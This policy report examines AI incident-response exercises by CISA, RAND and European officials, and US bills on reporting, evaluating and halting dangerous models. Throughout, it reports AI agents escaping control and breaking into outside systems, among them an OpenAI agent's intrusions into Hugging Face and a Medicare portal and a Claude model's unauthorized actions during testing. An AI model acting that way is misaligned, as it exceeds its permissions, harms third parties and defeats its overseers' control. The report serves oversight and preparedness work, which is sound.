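Federal agencies have practiced responding to attacks on AI systems, but no public federal exercise appears to have involved an AI system acting on its own. The closest substitute is a game that RAND ran four times in 2025 with officials and analysts. The players doubted that the government could shut down the machines at risk and wanted a response plan that, as far as they knew, nobody had written.

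Nearly all the published AI exercises are tabletops, in which people talk through an imaginary crisis without using real systems. A tabletop can show that a plan is missing, but not how quickly people would act or whether the law would let them.

### The two JCDC exercises of 2024

On June 13, 2024, CISA held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, according to CISA. OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palo Alto Networks sent people, as did the FBI, the NSA and the Defense Department.

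The scenario had a human attacker. Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, highlighted phishing messages written with AI and an employee who was tricked into downloading a malicious AI model onto the company's systems. Participants discussed how their organizations would share information and work together on the response.

Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the second exercise in September. This time the participants included infrastructure companies that were adding AI to their operations, and they tested a draft of CISA's playbook for reporting AI incidents. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists aims that include studying how companies handle a multistage AI incident and finding weaknesses in industry and government plans.

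CISA said the two exercises "helped refine the playbook," which came out two weeks after its end-of-2024 target. CISA has published the first scenario, but apparently not the second, the draft playbook or a report on what went wrong. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which parts of the playbook came from the exercises, or whether participants struggled with anything the final version still leaves out.

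In *Thoughts*, josephtlucas, an apparent participant, praised CISA for running the exercise well and wanted more exercises, but called "information sharing" too broad a problem to solve. He suggested asking what specific information each organization lacks, which would also show what might persuade it to take part. The checklist in the finished playbook does some of this, at least for the information CISA needs from companies.

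The two exercises probably did not test what happens when a developer's own model causes the incident, because the first was about an attack and the second tested a playbook that covers only attacks.

### How RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises work

RAND's exercises on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, come closer to that problem. RAND first used its "Day After" method to study nuclear proliferation. In 1995 it ran a version about information warfare six times in five months, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*.

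Girven reported that by late 2025, RAND had run 52 sessions of the AGI version in about a year, using nine scenarios. The sessions totaled more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people for two hours per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of sessions in the hundreds.

The players need no preparation. In the sessions with published details, they usually act as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs the group on the crisis, and the players discuss their options and recommend a course of action. The crisis then develops, usually for the worse, and they decide again. Notetakers record which questions divided the group and which plans or abilities the players wished they had.

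### The Robot Insurgency scenario

Smith and colleagues ran Robot Insurgency, the scenario closest to a loss of control, four times over two months starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power plants. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The government does not know who is responsible.

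In the second turn, set a week later, investigators have confirmed that AI agents carried out the attack without human direction. The agents, whose goals are unknown, have spread around the world and started taking over factories.

**Attribution.** The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favored | China's role |
|---|---|---|
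| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member of the coalition |
| AI agents acting alone | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents from spreading | Close partner |

The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess about who was responsible could do serious harm in the first few days. The players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, and suggested strengthening defenses for infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

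In the game, players learn what was behind the attack after a week. That is close to the nine days OpenAI took to connect its agents to the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. But that case involved one main victim and a developer willing to admit its role. Investigators of a worldwide attack might have neither advantage.

In all four sessions, the players wanted to shut down the machines most at risk but doubted that the government could do it. Officials would need to know which systems were in use and which companies could switch them off, and some of the manufacturers would be abroad. The players also did not know which infrastructure was most exposed, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. That list covers whole industries, so it doesn't help much in deciding which water plant to disconnect first.

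Some players proposed building physical shutdown switches into robots, in case an attacker had compromised the software. In two sessions, players worried about the security and civil rights risks of putting such switches in so many products. Players' ideas for fighting back ranged from cutting off a single data center to setting off an electromagnetic pulse. In a separate study, Vermeer, a co-author of the report, found that such a pulse was unlikely to be reliable.

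One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the phone and data networks that officials would need to coordinate a response. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. All four groups wanted a back channel to China set up before any crisis.

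The players also thought the government would need outside help to understand the agents. Most people with the right expertise work for AI companies, and officials would have to get information about the agents' activity from the owners of the affected networks.

### How much weight can these findings bear?

Fifty people played Robot Insurgency, and only 17 of them were current or former government officials. The first three sessions had 39 players, of whom six were officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organizations. All 11 players in the fourth session were officials.

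The findings that came up in all four sessions are the strongest, because a group made up entirely of officials reached them too. These include the doubts about a shutdown and the wish for a channel to China. Only one group warned about compromised phone networks. The warning is sensible, but the game provides little evidence that officials in general would think of it.

Smith and colleagues invited people from the Defense, State, Treasury and Commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. They do not mention inviting anyone from Homeland Security, which leads the work with victims in a real cyber incident, or from the Justice Department, which leads the criminal investigation. Someone from CISA, which is part of Homeland Security, might have known more about which utilities to call, or might have confirmed that nobody had a list of them.

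The design also shaped some of the conclusions. Many players thought an effective response to the agents might be nearly impossible, but in the scenario the agents had already spread around the world before anyone identified them. RAND set out to learn which abilities and plans the players wanted, so the long lists of both are unsurprising. The players did not have to pay for anything on the lists. Some items are RAND's inferences, because the notetakers recorded needs that a discussion implied as well as those that players stated.

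Girven describes the goal of RAND's games as "not prediction but preparedness." Smith and colleagues planned to run the scenario again with changes, such as giving players a way to identify the attacker quickly. Comparing those sessions with the first four would show more about whether faster attribution leads to better decisions, although differences between the groups could still explain the result.

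### Relying on the developer's account

RAND's other exercises involve different emergencies, but some exposed a similar dependence on AI companies. In the Two Moonshots scenario, by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), China announces a $200 billion effort to build AGI within a year. An American company then claims to have already built AGI and asks the U.S. government for immediate support. Girven reported that players in the six sessions wanted a credible way to verify technical claims like this one.

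European officials ran into the same problem in three exercises described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands or France played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting its own mistake.

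The ministers could not assess the model independently and had to rely on the developer's account, which might have been biased. They also had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what kind of event they were facing instead of responding to it. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the government lost the influence it had gained by dealing with a single company.

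These officials were not American and the attackers were human, but the exercises support the concern that a government without its own technical staff would have trouble questioning a developer after an agent escape. The lack of a threshold would probably matter even more in the United States, where several agencies could claim jurisdiction.

In a third RAND scenario, the accidental release of a virus designed with AI caused a pandemic. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of the exercise with 119 participants. The scenario shows that an AI emergency might reach health officials before any cyber agency.

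### Has the federal government rehearsed an AI acting on its own?

No federal agency appears to have publicly reported holding such an exercise in 2025 or 2026. Agencies keep some exercises secret, so one may have taken place.

The nearest public example is a tabletop exercise that the Army held at the Pentagon on April 27, 2026. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) says that 14 senior cybersecurity executives took part to discuss how AI could help defend networks. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reported that the group considered how to lure and manipulate an enemy's AI agents and which defensive tasks software could eventually handle without people. A trap for an enemy's agent might also catch an escaped one. But the Army was preparing for agents sent by an adversary, so it did not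 have to consider what to do if an American company's agent was responsible.

In a July 2026 war game, House members considered how to respond to AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a broader full-day exercise that Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted in spring 2025 on how AI might develop and what that would mean for security.

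AI companies are rehearsing too, but partly for a different purpose. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were preparing for the political reaction to a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely trigger was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Their planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress, which would not help restore those services. OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold preparedness exercises but said it did not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

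### What a tabletop exercise can and cannot prove

Tabletop exercises are useful for finding gaps. If a dozen experienced people cannot say who would order a data center to disconnect, there is probably no well-known procedure for it. The discussion can also show that two agencies each expect the other to act first. Finding problems like these takes only a few hours, and agencies can fix some of them cheaply.

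A smooth discussion in an exercise is weak evidence of readiness. Players can recommend isolating a data center without finding a law that allows it or persuading the owner to agree. They don't have to wait for a security clearance, wake an engineer or search through damaged logs. RAND's players considered a week of crisis in two hours, so the sessions could not measure how long any step would take.

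Two recent commentaries criticize ordinary cyber preparation on similar grounds. In FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), Kathy Hsu argues that a completed assessment cannot show whether today's defenses and procedures will work together. She wants agencies and infrastructure companies to judge their joint exercises by shared criteria. In *Train as you fight*, West and Gologorsky (2026) call for realistic, military-style exercises that expose problems before an attack does.

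A more realistic drill for an agent escape might begin with a developer sending CISA a mock report late on a Saturday night. CISA's staff would have to find the right person at a hospital, and the hospital's engineers would have to disconnect a test server. Observers could time each step and note where the message got stuck.

In the Medicare breach, Services Australia took four days to pass on OpenAI's warning. A tabletop exercise could easily have missed this delay, because the facilitator normally gives the warning directly to the people who need it.

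## How do think tanks and members of Congress want to change the federal response?

Most of the proposals from think tanks and members of Congress would make developers report serious AI incidents, give the government more people who can test models, or decide who has the authority to stop a dangerous one. Some, such as better exercises, need little more than staff time. The proposals that would do the most to address an agent escape need new laws, and Congress does not appear to have passed any by early December 2026.

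### Closer links between agencies and companies

In November 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) made one of the broadest sets of recommendations. Egan, Michaels and Withers argue in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* that an AI incident could affect infrastructure, banks and national defense at once, so the people who would respond need to know each other beforehand.

They want CISA to update its response playbooks with help from AI companies and computing providers, which would probably be among the first to notice an incident. The playbooks would define an AI incident to include attacks on AI systems, attacks carried out with AI, and failures or misuse that could endanger critical infrastructure or national security. This definition, like the AI Action Plan, might not cover an AI agent that broke into a small software company.

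CNAS also wants AI companies to join the AI-ISAC and wants CISA to lead regular tabletop exercises with agencies, companies and nonprofits. It suggests competitions in which teams attack and defend AI systems, which would train responders and produce data on how the systems fail. It also suggests that the government could test whether AI companies are ready for a national security emergency, much as regulators stress-test banks. For example, a test might give a developer one hour to find and stop every copy of a model, a task that took OpenAI more than a week in July.

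These recommendations require little new law, but companies could decline to take part, and CISA is short of staff to run the exercises. The AI Action Plan had already called for new playbooks and an AI-ISAC, but neither appears to exist yet.

### An independent board to investigate incidents

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI decided which week METR and Redwood Research would examine. Egan and colleagues propose a federal board that would choose its own investigations. They modeled it on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden ordered in 2021 and the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022. That board had up to 20 members from federal agencies and companies such as Google and Microsoft, and it could investigate significant cyber incidents and publish its findings.

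In May 2023, hackers backed by the Chinese government got into US officials' email through Microsoft's cloud. That September, Microsoft published an incorrect explanation of the cause. The Cyber Safety Review Board's report, released in April 2024, described a "cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors" and called the company's security culture inadequate. Egan and colleagues argue that the report held Microsoft to account in a way its own management had not.

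However, the board completed only three major investigations. Its members worked part-time, and it could not force companies to provide evidence. When it began investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against telecommunications companies, some companies became reluctant to share information. The Trump administration dismissed the members in early 2025, before they had finished the investigation. Troy Edgar, the deputy secretary of homeland security, said the board "was going in the wrong direction" but that the department would re-form it at the right time.

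CNAS proposes an AI Security Review Board with full-time members, so that it could run several investigations at once. The board would publish its criteria for choosing cases and offer companies some protection from liability in return for cooperating. It could also subpoena companies, though Congress would have to grant it that power. Such a board could have demanded OpenAI's records of the decision to continue testing after the June alert.

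This plan has some problems. Many of the people qualified to serve work for the few companies the board would investigate, or for their competitors. The Microsoft report came out almost a year after the break-in, and an AI developer might replace its models several times in that period. CNAS also does not say how far the liability protection would go. If it kept victims such as Hugging Face from using the board's evidence in court, an investigation might leave them worse off.

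### Mandatory incident reports

In November 2025, CNAS wanted the White House to plan for mandatory information sharing in case voluntary arrangements failed. The following July, after the Hugging Face intrusion, its *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) called for mandatory incident reporting, including for models that developers use only internally.

The commentary cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who pointed out that companies face more pressure to disclose an incident if it harms someone else. A developer can keep an agent's misbehavior secret if it happens only on the developer's own computers. CNAS therefore also wants developers to report on their monitoring systems and security practices. Otherwise, a developer that rarely checked its agents could appear safer than one that checked them carefully.

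CNAS suggests amending the 2015 information-sharing act to cover misalignment explicitly. Lawyers would then have less reason to remove an AI agent's reasoning from a log before sending it to another company. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could also issue guidance confirming that developers may work together on alignment problems without breaking antitrust law. This guidance would be easier to get than the amendment, since Congress has struggled just to keep the act in force.

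Legislators were interested in AI incident reporting before the 2026 escapes. *Ross, Beyer Introduce Legislation to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Security, Mitigate Risk Incidents*, from the office of Rep. Deborah Ross, describes a 2024 bill that would have added AI to existing cyber reporting systems and created an AI Security Center. In June 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require companies to disclose significant AI risks and incidents.

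The FRONTIER Act followed in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill would require any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to report incidents, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) follows California's SB 53 in listing four types of "critical safety incident," but it would count two of them, the theft of a model's weights and a loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. SB 53 counts those two only if someone dies or is injured.

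The bill's definitions do not include "loss of control," and how the term is interpreted could decide whether developers must report most agent escapes. If engineers stop an escaped agent the next day, its developer has lost control in the everyday sense but not in Gruetzemacher's strict sense, so the developer could choose the strict reading and not report the escape.

The July text would also require large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The requirement would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. An outside auditor would check every year whether each developer was following its framework.

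LawAI, a legal research organization, compares the reporting rules in GAAIA, an earlier draft, to those of California and New York. Even New York's 72-hour deadline would be too long to help contain an agent that is still moving between companies.

### Who could stop a dangerous model?

Egan and colleagues list several existing emergency powers that are a poor fit for an American developer that refuses to shut down an agent. The president often uses the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but it covers only emergencies that originate at least in substantial part abroad. CISA can order civilian agencies to act within hours or days, but it cannot order a private AI developer to do so. In 2024, for example, it gave agencies two days to disconnect a vulnerable remote-access product.

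In August 2026, five Democratic senators criticized the administration's response to the Hugging Face intrusion as too passive, CyberScoop reported. They also thought the administration had overreached in June, when the Commerce Department suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. They warned that unpredictable interventions could drive customers to Chinese models.

Three proposals in Congress would give the government clearer power to block AI models: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

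| Proposal | Who would examine models? | How could the government stop a model? | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent organizations | By blocking dangerous models, though without binding federal safety standards | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | By refusing the approval a developer needs before release | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
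| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | By blocking release or issuing an emergency order to halt a model | Two House Democrats and one Republican |

A power to block releases would not have been enough to prevent the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI never planned to release the research model that did most of the damage. The SAFE AI Act would address this problem more directly by having government evaluators test models before developers use them internally.

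Those evaluators could also help after an escape. Investigators now depend on the developer for nearly all their evidence. An evaluator already inside the company might know the model and who keeps its logs. The other two bills rely on independent organizations. Under the July version of FRONTIER, those organizations would have to get a federal license and prove their independence from the AI industry, but the largest developers would still hire their own examiners.

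The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which should make it easier for a company like Hugging Face to recover its losses. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would require incident reports and impose civil penalties for violations. The bill's emergency power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger."

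Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three but criticize its timing. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. At first, the secretary could have the power to stop a model but lack many of the evaluators needed to judge whether it was dangerous.

None of the three bills is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors released their draft text only on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill it has not passed will expire. The sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

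### More people who can test models

On October 13, 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration to expand CAISI's staff and responsibilities. They wrote to Jay Clayton, chair of the Super Intelligence Force, and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

The senators want CAISI to lead work on measurable safety and security standards. These would cover the places where companies develop, test and use models internally, and would include protections against agents that escape, enter outside systems or exceed their permissions (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Three days later, NIST, NSA and CISA published their practices for control incidents, which partly overlap with the proposed standards but are voluntary.

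The letter also calls for federal test sites at CAISI, the Energy Department and the national laboratories. Officials there would check whether models could escape a sandbox, attack infrastructure or help someone build a weapon. Universities and qualified companies would test models too. Developers now choose most of their outside testers. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in September that OpenAI had invited METR to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion and that nondisclosure agreements limit what METR's researchers can discuss.

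More test sites would also give agents more places to escape from. A Claude model took unauthorized actions online while the UK AI Security Institute was testing it, and the same could happen at an American laboratory. The government would then be the operator and would have to notify victims and investigate its own staff.

Most plans for CAISI depend on a larger budget. CNAS put its annual funding at about $10 million in July 2026, while Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) gave a figure of $15 million in June. Britain's AI Security Institute receives about $88 million a year. In its 2025 report, CNAS proposed $59.2 million for CAISI:

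- $34.2 million for 100 employees, including 10 cyber experts and 10 biology experts
- $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel
- $5 million for computing

The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have authorized $100 million a year and let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate funding law, because an authorization only permits spending.

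### AI as a critical infrastructure sector

The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in August 2026 that the government make AI a critical infrastructure sector and put CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. The sector would include model developers, data centers and makers of AI chips. Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, who wrote the proposal, argue that many industries now depend on a handful of models, so one attack could disrupt several industries at once.

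Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would give companies access to federal services, often free, according to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026). These include help responding to incidents and staying in operation, security software, and threat intelligence tailored to the company. Maksimov told Johnson that CISA was the best choice to lead because it already manages eight sectors and works on problems that cross industries. Data centers also face physical attacks, and Iranian drones have hit some of Amazon's.

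Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expects the government to eventually cover at least the most advanced models, in either a new sector or an existing one. But he also expects a fight over who would lead, and notes that the space and cloud computing industries have asked for the same status.

CISA's staff shortage is a more immediate problem. If the agency also serves some of the world's richest companies, small water utilities may get even less help. AI developers can afford their own security teams, so they have more use for classified intelligence about foreign hackers, which they cannot buy.

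The designation is also meant mainly for companies under attack. If a thief tried to steal a model's weights, CISA could help the developer defend them. But designation alone would not require the developer to tell CISA when its own agent attacked someone else.

### Contacts with allies and rivals

An escaped agent can cross a border within seconds, as an OpenAI agent did when it got into Australia's Medicare portal. Egan and colleagues want agencies to agree in advance with other countries on how to identify and contain AI incidents. CISA already has a plan for working with foreign cyber response teams and could extend it to cover AI.

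They also recommend talks with China that would include officials, academics and people from industry. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, countries drew up a convention on helping each other after nuclear accidents, and the United States and the Soviet Union both joined it.

The talks would cost little and could start without a treaty. The main objection is that a rival might learn how to attack American companies from a detailed account of how an agent escaped. Egan and colleagues want safeguards for intelligence and strategic interests, but do not think the risk rules out cooperation. The first talks could cover safer subjects, such as whom to call and how to tell an escaped agent from a deliberate attack.

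### The case against mandates

Opponents of mandates worry about the cost to companies. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so a developer might have to report one escape to the federal government, California and New York, each with its own form and deadline. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that matched industry practice had become law. It suggests these laws could guide a single federal framework that reduces the burden.

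Cost is a better argument against licensing every model than against requiring developers to report serious incidents. A developer has to investigate a serious escape anyway, and the largest developers can easily pay someone to write a report. The cost could become significant if the rules also covered every near miss.

A second objection is that regulators may be unable to write clear rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the phrase "critical safety incident" to CIRCIA's central term, which remained unsettled four years after Congress passed the law. The paper also criticizes a framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release. If CAISI did not finish in time, the developer could release the model anyway, so the rule's effectiveness would depend on CAISI's staff.

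Reports could also leak. A good account of an escape describes the flaws the agent exploited, some of which other companies may not have fixed. A government database of these accounts would therefore tempt hackers, as critics warned about Gold Eagle. The July version of FRONTIER calls for secure submission and protection of trade secrets, but it would also let state attorneys general sign up to receive reports, creating more copies to protect. Developers could reduce the danger by first reporting who was affected and what traces the agent left, then sharing the technical details later with a smaller group.

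Finally, penalties could discourage developers from looking for incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic found several of their agents' intrusions by voluntarily searching old test records. If each discovery could bring a fine, a company's lawyers might advise a narrower search. To prevent this, a law could punish concealment more severely than the incident, or require developers to search.

The experts in RAND's study of legal and policy measures doubted most of the options, and mandates most of all. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and usually see a summary of the group's answers before the next one. These measures came out highest and lowest:

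- **Most promising:** incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards.
- **Least promising:** mandatory audits, government restrictions on who can do certain things, and mandatory safety standards.

The experts thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years. The RAND researchers suggested disclosure programs and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws.

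These results are useful but dated, because the experts answered before the AI Action Plan and well before the escapes of 2026. They might now view mandatory audits more favorably, although nothing Congress has done yet contradicts their views on federal action.

The administration has meanwhile tried to pressure developers without a new law. Hashim and colleagues reported that the Super Intelligence Force has given developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, though it cannot itself punish a company that misses the deadline.

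### Preparing the people who would be harmed

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), argues that the country should prepare for frequent AI accidents. Jackson bases this on normal accident theory and the observation that companies are adding fast, unpredictable agents to already complicated systems. Most of the resulting incidents would fall well short of a national catastrophe, but together they could cancel out much of the country's gains from AI.

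Jackson therefore thinks countries should compete for the net benefits of AI, meaning its benefits minus the harm from accidents and misuse. A country that adopted AI later but recovered quickly from failures could eventually overtake one that adopted it first. This gives a government focused on beating China a reason to spend on backups and recovery plans as well as data centers.

Companies, cities and individuals can do some of this work without waiting for Congress. For example, a hospital might keep a way to schedule patients without its AI agent and practice using it. If the agent failed, the hospital could then keep treating patients before anyone knew whether the cause was a hacker, a software fault or the agent's own behavior.

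Jackson argues from hypothetical scenarios and analogies, which cannot show how much a given backup would save. Resilience also does not stop an agent that is still breaking into other companies, or make its developer admit responsibility. Unless developers contribute, hospitals and utilities that had no part in building the model would pay much of the cost.
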